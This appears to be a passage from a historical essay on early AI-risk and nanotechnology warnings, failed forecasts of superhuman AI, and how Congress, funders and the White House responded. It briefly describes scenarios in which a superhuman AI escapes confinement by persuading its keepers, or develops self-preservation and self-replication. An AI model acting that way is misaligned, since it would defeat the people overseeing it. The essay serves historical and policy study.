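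Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence. People had feared that they would destroy computer networks, but programmers had kept them to a nuisance without any regulation. Langdon Winner, a political theorist who testified beside him, replied that computer viruses stay within computers, while the products of nanotechnology would enter human bodies and the environment. Winner had the stronger argument, because people can wipe a computer and start again, which they can't do with a biosphere. Kurzweil expected society to respond far more seriously to a deadly replicator, but a serious response wouldn't help if the first outbreak left no chance to recover.

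Kurzweil supported narrow bans, which he called "fine-grained relinquishment". Engineers would agree not to build machines that could replicate in a natural environment. Each machine would also have to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central computer, so that nobody could start a runaway process by accident. He explained that a determined attacker could defeat this safeguard by giving the machine enough memory to store the instructions. Against deliberate misuse, he could only propose that defenders stay ahead of attackers.

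### The hearing of April 2003

The House Science Committee heard Kurzweil, Winner and two other witnesses on 9 April 2003, while it was considering a bill to fund nanotechnology research. The committee's staff wrote in the hearing charter that many experts had dismissed Joy's predictions as better suited to science fiction, "but his article did energize a debate". They added that Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about murderous swarms of tiny robots, had brought Joy's concerns to a wider public a few months earlier. Kurzweil told the members that Joy's essay had partly inspired the hearing.

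Few of the members feared grey goo, and the chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said he did not. Several were more worried that the public might turn against nanotechnology as it had turned against genetically modified food. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, described how that industry had gone from "wow" to "yuck" to "bankrupt". She considered tiny robots a distraction from a more ordinary problem, which was that sunscreens already contained nanoscale particles and nobody knew whether these were harmful. She guessed that less than 1% of the nearly $1 billion a year in nanotechnology funding went to research on its effects on society and the environment.

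Winner wanted Congress to assemble small panels of ordinary citizens, chosen rather like juries, to hear experts and give advice. He didn't trust professional ethicists to do this alone, because they "rarely say 'no'".

Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes and studies advanced nanotechnology, asked for a panel of unbiased physicists to decide whether molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines build large objects atom by atom, was possible. She argued that delay would make the work less safe. A project begun in 2003 would have to be large enough for other countries to watch, but better tools would later let small groups do the same work in secret. She cited estimates that a focused project could succeed in 10 to 15 years. Like Moravec's crash programme of 1978, these estimates depended on somebody paying for the work.

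Then Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, changed the subject to intelligence, which he called "the most explosive thing in the universe". He asked each witness how many years nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. He advised them to pick a number too large for anyone to hold against them, "because we will forget your answer in less than a decade".

| Witness | Main request to Congress | What the 2003 Act provided | Years until superhuman intelligence |
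|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 3–5% of the budget for ethical, legal and social questions | research on these questions, but no fixed share | 26 |
| Colvin | 3–5% of the budget, with environmental effects included | environmental research, but no fixed share | 45 |
| Winner | citizens' panels | citizens' panels as one option for public discussion | "I hope never" |
| Peterson | a feasibility review of molecular manufacturing | a feasibility study of molecular self-assembly | 25–30 |

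None of these predicted dates has arrived yet, since the earliest is 2028. Colvin doubted that anyone could build the self-replicating machines of the grey goo scenario in the proposed ways. She also said that worries about superior intelligence were too distant to study accurately. Yet she expected that within 45 years there would be such an intelligence, which some people in the room found frightening.

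Peterson said she was surprised that the question had come up in Congress. She was used to people calling her own work science fiction, and her answer was that a picture of the world thirty years ahead may be wrong if it sounds like science fiction, but is definitely wrong if it doesn't.

### How superhuman AI got into the Act

The bill that Boehlert and others introduced in February 2003 already provided for research on societal and ethical concerns, but it didn't mention AI. The committee approved it on 1 May, with $2.36 billion over three years (Mark, 2003, *Nanotechnology Hits Congressional Fast Track*). By then Sherman had amended it to add the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence" to the concerns that researchers should study (Semiconductor Digest, *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House*). He also tried to reserve 5% of the research budget for societal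 and ethical questions, but the final Act sets aside no share for them.

The Act became law on 3 December 2003. Its text, in the United States Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018), requires the national nanotechnology programme to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns. These include the possibility that people might use nanotechnology to make themselves more intelligent, or to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". If "nonhuman intelligence" was the amendment's own phrase, somebody reworded it between May and December. Sherman is still very probably the source of the clause, because the subject is so unusual and he had pressed it so hard.

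The clause requires officials only to ensure that the concerns "are considered", through research, activities at nanotechnology centres and public discussion. Nobody has to stop a project or apply for a licence, and the clause covers AI only where nanotechnology helps to create it. An agency could arguably comply by paying for studies of toxic particles. Even when the National Science Foundation invited proposals on nanotechnology's wider effects on society in 2001, it received few and funded none.

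Although Congress asked officials to think about the consequences of nanotechnology, the rest of the Act is nearly the opposite of what Joy wanted. He had asked scientists to hold back, but Congress funded them to go faster, aiming to ensure American leadership in nanotechnology and speed up its use by industry. The Act authorised about $3.2 billion over four years for the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy alone.

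In the Act, Congress ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines for responsible development. It named six topics, including self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The Council accepted the assignment as part of a review it published in 2006, and its *Statement of Task* reproduces the whole list. A congressman's amendment had thus turned concern about superhuman AI into a question for an official scientific committee. The assignment doesn't show that any agency spent money or changed a rule because of the AI clause. When Congress amended the Act in January 2017, it changed how often the reviews take place but left that clause unchanged.

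### How much of this was Joy's doing

Joy's essay was one of several causes of the hearing. The National Academy of Sciences had already recommended more research on nanotechnology's effects on society, the fight over genetically modified food had frightened the industry's supporters, and Crichton's novel had revived the subject. The bill would probably have contained an ethics provision even without Joy's essay.

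The AI clause depended more on Sherman. If no member had cared about the subject, Congress would probably have funded nanotechnology without mentioning AI. Sherman (2023), in *Issues of the Day*, told the House that he had first addressed "engineered intelligence" 23 years earlier, around the time of Joy's essay, which may or may not be where he got the idea.

Congress wrote the concern into law three years and eight months after the essay appeared, although many experts had dismissed Joy and none of the dates he had predicted had arrived. A warning can evidently influence a law without convincing most experts, at least when the resulting clause costs almost nothing. Failed predictions can't explain why the experts dismissed Joy, since it was too early for any to have failed. The more likely reason, given in the hearing charter, is that the scenarios sounded like science fiction.

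### Nanotechnology's misses and AI risk

Two of Joy's dates have passed. Molecular electronics didn't become a lucrative industry by 2010, and nobody had built a general-purpose assembler by 2020. The fear of grey goo has also faded. Someone who had believed in the danger on Joy's word could reasonably trust him less.

The loss of credibility could be large. Suppose a listener takes Joy's "quite likely" to mean an 80% chance of assemblers by 2020, and is evenly split between his judgement and that of a critic who put the chance at 20%. When assemblers fail to appear by 2020, her confidence in Joy's judgement about nanotechnology falls from 50% to 20%. If she thinks there is an even chance that his judgement about robots shares the same fault, her confidence in his judgement about robots falls to 35%.

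She has some reason to think Joy's forecasts of assemblers and intelligent robots share the fault, since he assumed rapid progress in hardware for both and counted on molecular electronics to supply the robots' computing power. But assemblers also pose problems of chemistry that AI doesn't, and anyone with the right equipment can copy a computer program in moments without an assembler. Joy had treated copying inside a computer network as a nuisance that could at worst disable machines or networks, and he expected the serious danger to come from replication in the physical world. The failure of assemblers removes one route to catastrophe, but it doesn't affect the argument that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that they could no longer safely switch them off.

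A critic would have a stronger case against someone who had put dates on forecasts about both technologies, as Eliezer Yudkowsky did before he became famous for warning about AI. Showing that the nanotechnology scare damaged the credibility of AI risk would require evidence that later sceptics cited the scare as a reason for their disbelief. Brown and Duguid argued in the other direction in 2001, using AI's failures to cast doubt on an alarm that was largely about nanotechnology.

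General mockery isn't enough either. On another occasion, Sherman told the Science Committee that a supercomputer might exceed human intelligence in about 25 years. Wonkette's *Brad Sherman*, a post on a satirical politics site, made fun of him for protecting families from "the Robot Menace", but the joke doesn't depend on knowing about grey goo.

Sherman kept raising the issue, but his timeline changed. In 2003 he had quoted Kurzweil's estimate of roughly thirty years, while in 2023 he told the House that engineered intelligence would not affect people until the second half of the century. By June 2026 he was treating it as a matter for immediate research. Sherman (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed that the government work with leading AI companies on ways to control whether their systems develop self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation or self-replication, the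 danger that had worried Joy most.

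## Singularity forecasts and the judgement of philanthropic funders

When Eliezer Yudkowsky was about twenty, he predicted dates for the arrival of nanotechnology and superhuman AI. Both dates passed without either arriving. He later did more than almost anyone else to spread the modern worry about AI risk, so his forecasts are an easy place to start for anyone who wants to cite old predictions as evidence against it. Philanthropic funders had a practical reason to examine his record and those of the futurists around him, because people who shared his worry were asking them for money.

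### Dates for the singularity

The futurists took their central idea from Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Like Moravec, he based this forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like Vinge's for thirty years. Vinge responded by naming calendar years, so that nobody could accuse him of moving the deadline. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

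Vinge's thirty-year forecast expired in 2023, so the opening table of cases counts it as a miss. But he also gave a more specific range, 2005 to 2030. If we use that range, the forecast stays open for another four years, and none of the warnings in the table has yet missed its date.

His argument for danger doesn't depend on the year. He doubted that people could keep a superhuman mind confined. If it thought a million times as fast as its keepers, every minute of their time would give it almost two years to think of advice that sounded helpful but would set it free. He also doubted that laws could stop the work, because any country that held back would leave the advantage to others.

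Ray Kurzweil is much more hopeful. He has dozens of patents, and his inventions include early text-recognition software, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). He predicts that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, quote this as a model of a prediction that anyone can check. He has also kept to that date, since the 26 years he gave in his 2003 testimony to Congress about nanotechnology also lead to 2029. He expects the singularity in about 2045, according to *Technological singularity*, an archived encyclopedia article.

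Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast who wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, probably through war, and that the best protection was to build a "seed AI" first, a program that would start out less intelligent than a person and redesign itself until it was far more intelligent. He set 2010 as the target and preferred 2005. He described 2010 as the probable deadline for beating nanotechnology, "not the most likely date". He guessed that $100,000 would get the work started and $300,000 would keep it going for at least three years. In July 2000 he and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

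*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) quotes two of Yudkowsky's forecasts. The first was part of a warning in 1999, when he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". The second, from 2001, was closer to a promise, since he expected his own team's AI to become superhuman between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

| Speaker | Written | Expected event | Date | Status, December 2026 |
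|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | The same, with "surprise" if it came later | 2030 | open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | about 2045 | open |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | Nanotechnology that could destroy humanity | 2010 | missed |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | His team's AI becomes superhuman | 2005–2020 | missed |
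| Yudkowsky | 2017 | AI kills everyone (a half-serious bet) | 1 January 2030 | open |

Outsiders did not always tell the futurists apart. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a journalist recalled a 2008 interview with Yudkowsky that went badly because the journalist had mistaken him for a disciple of Kurzweil. People who group the futurists together like this are likely to hold one futurist's failed forecasts against all of them.

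### Ninety-five predictions

Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute tried to find out whether people who predict dates for human-level AI have any skill at it. They used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the institute had gathered from literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, including 62 by experts and 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts.

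Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. If somebody gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if somebody gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. When a prediction concerned superhuman AI, or AI slightly below the human level, he used its date unchanged.

The expert predictions that Armstrong and Sotala examined often differed by fifty years. The most common forecast was 16 to 25 years from the time of writing, given in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not improve predictions of dates.

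They also tested a popular joke that futurists always predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 of the predictions, and the joke was wrong, as only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

Their explanation for the experts' poor record is convincing. People get good at predicting when they find out quickly whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades and get only one result. It is also easier to estimate how long known work will take than to predict when someone will have a new idea, and nobody knew how many new ideas AI still needed.

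The statistics are weaker than this explanation. With samples of 62 and 33, experts and non-experts could differ by 15 or 20 percentage points without the data clearly showing it. The comparison with failed predictions has a bigger problem, because it could include only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012. It leaves out anyone who said "forty years" in 1990, even if that prediction turns out to be wrong.

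The saying that AI is always twenty years away also needs evidence from many decades, but a later version of the collection covers few. By Muehlhauser's count, only 5 of its 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, while 18 came from the futurists of the 1990s and 23 from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser lists 29 others, but only 19 would fit his total.) With so many forecasts from about the same time, a cluster around twenty years ahead may show only that many people then expected AI in the early 2030s.

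Muehlhauser also pointed out that the collection's compilers had close ties to the people in it. The institute that paid for the search, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, had created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Compilers who knew more people in mainstream machine learning might have found quite different forecasts.

AI Impacts later reworked the data and did find that futurists and researchers who worked specifically on general AI tended to give earlier dates than other AI researchers. This is a reason not to treat all the predictors as one group, though it doesn't show who was right.

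Armstrong and Sotala recommended being much more uncertain about any predicted date for AI. A sceptic can fairly cite this against Kurzweil's prediction of 2029, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that human-level AI is a century away.

### Karnofsky's refusal in 2012

The first big test with a funder came in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend the institute to donors. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which recommends charities.

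He had three main objections to the institute's ideas. He thought a superhuman AI would still be extremely dangerous even if it pursued a goal its designers believed safe, because they might be wrong. He thought the institute had overlooked the difference between an agent, which acts in the world, and a tool, which works out an answer and shows it to a person, as a route planner for drivers does. He also thought the institute's picture of the future required too many separate things to be true at once.

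The obvious weakness in the point about tools is that developers have a good reason to build agents even if tools are safer, because agents leave their users with less work. But Karnofsky also doubted the organisation itself. It had few impressive endorsements, it had achieved little that outsiders could check, and he thought it had too high an opinion of its own rationality.

Karnofsky's main objections were about the institute's arguments and competence, not a missed date, although Yudkowsky's target of 2010 had passed two years earlier. His complaint about achievements comes closest to being about the forecast, because the institute had set out to build a superhuman AI and had nothing like one to show. But he could have made the same complaint if the institute had never named a year. His refusal probably delayed substantial funding for AI risk work.

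### What Open Philanthropy made of the old hype

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. He had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk and planned to spend heavily on it. The organisation also faced the cry-wolf argument. Muehlhauser wrote that its staff had met the view that AI was prone to "repeated over-hype" and present forecasts were therefore likely to be too optimistic as well. His study was meant to help them decide whether to adjust for this.

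He had run the Singularity Institute and its successor until 2015, so he was not a neutral judge. But he went back to the original sources, and his findings make the record look less repetitive than people assumed. He found only one large wave of excessive optimism among experts about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973, followed by a long quiet period.

This weakens the case for a discount but doesn't remove it. An expert's silence is not an accurate forecast, and Muehlhauser knew of no survey of expert opinion between 1972 and 2005. He also thought he would have found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's early criticism persuasive at the time, so he accepted that some sceptics had been right for good reasons. He proposed no figure for the discount and warned against drawing strong conclusions from the collection of individual predictions.

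That year Karnofsky published his own estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. He wrote that AI risk would probably be one of his priorities even without this belief, but that he needed it to justify ranking the cause as highly as he did.

A 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years can be enough to justify funding. Suppose a grant would do ten times as much good if transformative AI comes within twenty years as it would if AI comes later. The early case then contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the expected benefit, and the late case contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so more than half of the benefit comes from the outcome the funder thinks unlikely. If past failed forecasts persuaded the funder to lower the probability from 10% to 5%, the expected benefit would fall from 1.9 to 1.45, or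 by about a quarter. Failed forecasts could therefore shrink a budget based on this reasoning without eliminating it.

The grants were large by the standards of the field. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to start a research centre at Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. It also gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and several million dollars more in later years. There is no sign here that earlier forecasters' mistakes reduced the total, although nobody can say what it would have been if their forecasts had all been right.

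Open Philanthropy's staff later tried to measure how well people forecast ten or more years ahead, and mostly gave up. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* lists the difficulties. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, which is true or false depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Most old forecasts also came without probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether a mistaken forecaster had been confident or had thought the outcome unlikely. People argue for or against long-range forecasting by quoting a few successes or failures, and many lists of failed AI predictions are just as selective.

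### Garfinkel's case against deference

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying in public that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried that newcomers were accepting this on Yudkowsky's authority. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other clever person who had thought about the subject for a long time.

Garfinkel used the missed dates as evidence. He admitted that he had picked unflattering examples and that Yudkowsky had been about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast. Yudkowsky had also disowned everything he wrote before 2003. But Garfinkel thought the belief about nanotechnology was too similar to the later one about AI to ignore, because in both cases Yudkowsky was far more confident than other people that a new technology would soon bring disaster.

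He also criticised a debate from 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky had pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team that had a few deep insights and needed little computing power. Hanson thought computing power and stored knowledge mattered more, and the huge computers and datasets behind modern AI suggest that he was closer to the truth. (Hanson had his own miss, since he praised a project to type common sense into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end.)

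Garfinkel's argument is the clearest case so far of someone citing a person's missed dates against that person's later warnings about AI. The missed dates made him trust the man's numbers less, but he still thought the danger from AI deserved extremely serious attention. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few percent.

In a comment on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that a mixed record comes with having new ideas, and that people with cleaner records had mostly avoided big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought people should correct for that and keep listening to him.

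He illustrated this with a project that would be valuable only if some of Yudkowsky's main claims were right. Suppose Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance and every other researcher gives them 10%. A funder who treats Yudkowsky as just another researcher would use roughly 10%. Another funder might halve his 90% to 45% and give that figure 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%

The project then looks about twice as valuable, which Ngo considered a small difference in a field where all the estimates are so rough.

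Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, replied that funders often face choices where the exact probability matters far more. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic can save humanity in only one case in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, the same work can save humanity in half of all cases, which makes it 5,000 times as valuable. A funder dividing money between AI safety and pandemic prevention therefore has to decide which figure to believe.

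Shah was right about that sort of decision. But Ngo was also right that judging people by their misses rewards those who never commit to a prediction. In later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel wrote that he would either drop his overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly.

### Yudkowsky's case against Open Philanthropy

In December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) made the opposite criticism in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*. He accused Open Philanthropy of expecting AI too late and underestimating the danger. He said these beliefs had controlled its funding, and he invited people who knew better to prove him wrong.

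His main evidence was two reports by the organisation's researchers. He had already attacked one of them, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which had a median of around 2050. In the other, Joe Carlsmith multiplied the chances of several steps to estimate the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky thinks this method makes almost anything look unlikely. Six steps at 60% each come to less than 5%, and people tend to forget that the later steps may become more likely if the early ones turn out to be true. He said staff had told him that the two reports represented the views his institute would have to address if it wanted funding.

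He compared the organisation to a passenger in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. While others shout for everyone to get to the lifeboats, the passenger announces that, by his expert analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking within the week.

Shah accepted part of the description. He wrote that if one had to attribute a single view to the organisation in about 2020, it would be a median of roughly thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin. But he thought this made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders prefer to act on the cases where AI comes soon and the danger is high, which they have more chance of influencing. He also recalled that when he worked at the Berkeley centre, someone from Open Philanthropy refused to tell him what they believed, so that the researchers wouldn't adapt their views to please the funder.

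Buck Shlegeris, who runs an AI safety organisation, went further and said that a funder who really assumed a timeline of more than thirty years and a risk below 10% would have made very different grants. He pointed to Karnofsky's 2016 statement, which is better evidence than anyone's memory because Karnofsky published it nine years before the argument began.

Karnofsky replied that from about 2016 he had spent a lot of time asking what to do if only ten, five or even three years remained. In 2021 he still put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%. By the time of the dispute he thought it more likely than not by about 2031, which brought him much closer to Yudkowsky. But he argued that good decisions don't require an accurate forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. In his recollection, many people with the shortest timelines had wanted more money for technical research and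 less for policy, and he thought following their advice would have made things worse.

These answers mostly refute the claim that late forecast dates controlled funding, but they don't show that those dates were harmless. Yudkowsky replied that researchers who take money "just in case" tend to write papers that do more harm than good, and that grantees learn what a funder wants to hear even if nobody tells them. Shah's story is evidence against this, but only from a single case.

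Cotra's method could also produce dates other than her headline one. Daniel Kokotajlo, then known for expecting AI soon, replaced the assumptions in her spreadsheet with ones he found more plausible and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as proof that people choose the answer first and the assumptions afterwards. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his mind, though he agreed that intuition played a large part.

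Cautious forecasts about AI have also been wrong, so a list of failed predictions should include those that proved too low. One participant recalled a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records on other subjects expected the most expensive AI training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. In 2020, Cotra had forecast a run costing $1 billion by 2025.

Yudkowsky had become wary of giving dates. He said of Cotra's report that neither he nor Cotra knew the timing and that her premises were plainly false. Critics answered that he had implied dates anyway. Their clearest example was his bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 2030, which they will be able to cite as another failed forecast if it doesn't happen.

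### Who got the money

Nobody in the 2025 dispute claimed that earlier forecasters' premature predictions had led Open Philanthropy to expect AI to arrive late. If those predictions affected funding, they most likely affected who received it.

One participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled from the grant report that Open Philanthropy could have given MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million in 2016, and that it chose the bottom of the range because of the signal a bigger grant would send. The same person had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks, and that Open Philanthropy feared losing credibility if people linked it to MIRI. This second claim is hearsay, but it fits the pattern of the grants, since the large sums went to a Berkeley professor and to a company full of well-known engineers.

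The missed dates may have contributed to MIRI's reputation, but there were other reasons. Garfinkel thought some people dismissed Yudkowsky, who never attended college, because he lacked the usual credentials. Karnofsky had complained about weak arguments and few achievements. An academic could have reached the same verdict without knowing about the 2010 target.

People close to the funder also had a reason besides embarrassment to keep quiet about early dates. Another participant remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. They took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared that, if they spoke openly, others would decide AI was important enough to build and ignore the risk.

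## Hawking, Musk and the first government reports on AI, 2009–2018

After the 1970s, AI researchers mostly kept quiet about superhuman machines, so the public heard about them from people like Kevin Warwick and Ray Kurzweil. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional body for AI researchers, set up a panel to consider the long-term future of AI. In 2014 Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk made the danger of such machines famous, and governments soon began writing reports on AI. The panel and the officials could have cited half a century of failed forecasts as a reason to dismiss the danger, but they rarely did.

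### The panel at Asilomar

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AAAI, chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The members, who were leading AI researchers, talked by email and phone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering genes.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or a singularity, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The subgroup studying these questions wanted to tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explain why scientists felt comfortable. That explanation would have been useful, but the interim report doesn't include it.

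The panel could easily have pointed to old mistakes, since all the dates I. J. Good had predicted had passed by 2009. In describing the panel's task, AAAI credited Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion and Vernor Vinge with that of the singularity, but didn't mention their dates. Horvitz and Selman named Kurzweil as the leading utopian, but his main dates were still decades away.

Horvitz and Selman mentioned disappointment once, when comparing AI researchers with the biologists of 1975. They explained that the biologists had to act urgently because they had only just learned to modify genes, while AI researchers openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace", given earlier hopes. That is a fair reason to feel less hurried, but those hopes were held by people building AI. Slow progress would have been just as reassuring if nobody had ever made a forecast.

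The panel may also have been less united than its summary suggests. David McAllester chaired the subgroup on pace and control. A computer scientist who knew him reported in Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009) that McAllester wouldn't commit to a date for the singularity, but thought it could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. The writer defined the singularity simply as computers outthinking humans, so McAllester may have meant something milder than his colleagues did.

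Despite its doubts, the panel recommended more research on how to understand and verify what complex computer systems will do. Some members also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could work out how likely one was.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014. His central worry in the book is a case much like Norbert Wiener's bottle factory, except that the machine with the badly chosen goal is far more intelligent than its owners. In 1998 Bostrom had given a date for superhuman AI, but in the book he wrote that his argument didn't depend on a breakthrough being close, or on anyone being able to predict its timing.

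Hawking's first widely read warning was an article in *The Independent* on 1 May 2014, written with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The article was prompted by *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI. According to a University of Nottingham blog, they warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as "mere science fiction" might be the worst mistake in history. That December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Musk called AI probably the biggest threat to human existence and compared developing it to "summoning the demon".

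None of these remarks gives a year, but Musk gave a timeframe in March 2025. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, he answered 10% or 20%, within "5 to 10 years" (between 2030 and 2035), according to ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*.

An open letter on AI research in January 2015 was much milder than Hawking's remark, and even someone who thought his remark absurd could have signed it. The signatories wrote that AI research was making steady progress and could bring enormous benefits, and they asked for more work on how to gain them while avoiding the pitfalls.

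The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. They strongly expected someone to build a machine this century that could do most human professions, but thought it very difficult to predict when.

### Celebrities and specialists

Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, studied how these warnings reached governments. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) presents a chronology of press statements from 2014 to 2018 and traces their influence on policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. Galanos called people like Hawking and Musk "expanding experts" because they used authority earned in one field to speak about another. People who worked on AI were largely absent from the debate, and Galanos recommended bringing AI experts into policymaking.

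At a House of Commons Science and Technology Committee hearing on 24 May 2016, the chair, Nicola Blackwood, used her opening question to mention Musk's warning about summoning a demon with AI. She contrasted this with the view that general AI was decades away, and asked the witnesses what was realistic (*Oral evidence*, 2016).

Experts were less clearly absent from official inquiries. Answering Blackwood's question, Nick Jennings, a computer scientist representing the Royal Society, said that general AI was "an extremely long way away". An AAAI representative sat beside him. The White House also heard from the AAAI that year, and from researchers at OpenAI and Google's sister company X. Russell, who wrote the *Independent* article with Hawking, co-wrote a standard AI textbook. Galanos's account therefore explains how the subject reached politicians better than it explains their conclusions,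 which mostly matched what the specialists told them.

Galanos also interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019. In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos reports that the specialists described hype as a danger to their research, because people might expect or fear more than the researchers could deliver. Many admitted that they often exaggerated slightly themselves to win funding.

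This fear of hype is the clearest link in these years between old failures and the rejection of AI risk. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos said that researchers in symbolic AI, who program machines with explicit rules, were wary after past AI winters and often criticised warnings of existential risk. If broken promises had lost the field its funding before, exaggerated claims about danger might do so again. That gave researchers a good reason to want Hawking to stop speaking out, but it isn't evidence that he was wrong.

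### What the White House concluded

In 2016 the White House held workshops on AI and asked the public for comments. The Future of Life Institute, which works on catastrophic risks, said many speakers at the early workshops wanted officials to put short-term problems ahead of general AI.

The main report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came out on 12 October. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reprints its passages on superintelligence. The officials described the intelligence explosion fairly, and wrote that if machines took control of critical systems, people might end up "extinct at worst". This contradicts AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, which claims that US government documents from 2016 never list societal collapse among the risks of AI. The officials then concluded that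 such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) highlighted this sentence.

Their main argument was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears are justified. If superintelligence is a real danger, the best preparation is to deal with today's security, privacy and safety problems and to fund some research on more capable systems. Those things are worth doing even if it isn't. On this argument, the policies hardly depend on the probability of disaster, so a failed forecast that lowers that probability should hardly change them.

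The argument works for measures that require small sacrifices but not for those that require large ones. Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 50 units and a measure would prevent it. A research programme that means giving up 1 unit is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 2%. A strict limit on AI development that means giving up 20 units is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40%. Someone who cut her estimate from 50% to 25% because earlier forecasts had failed would keep the research and drop the limit. The officials could ignore the probability only because they weren't considering any measure that required a large sacrifice.

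In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard also doubted that the policies would be the same. He had argued since 2002 that the public should democratically control the development of superintelligent machines, and he thought the officials' low expectations had led to weak recommendations about transparency.

The officials' second reason was that they expected general AI to be at least decades away, in line with what they called the consensus of private-sector experts. They added that attempts to reach it by expanding narrow systems had made "little headway over many decades of research". The field's disappointing history therefore shaped the official view by making general AI seem distant. Like the AAAI panel, the officials cited slow progress rather than false alarms.

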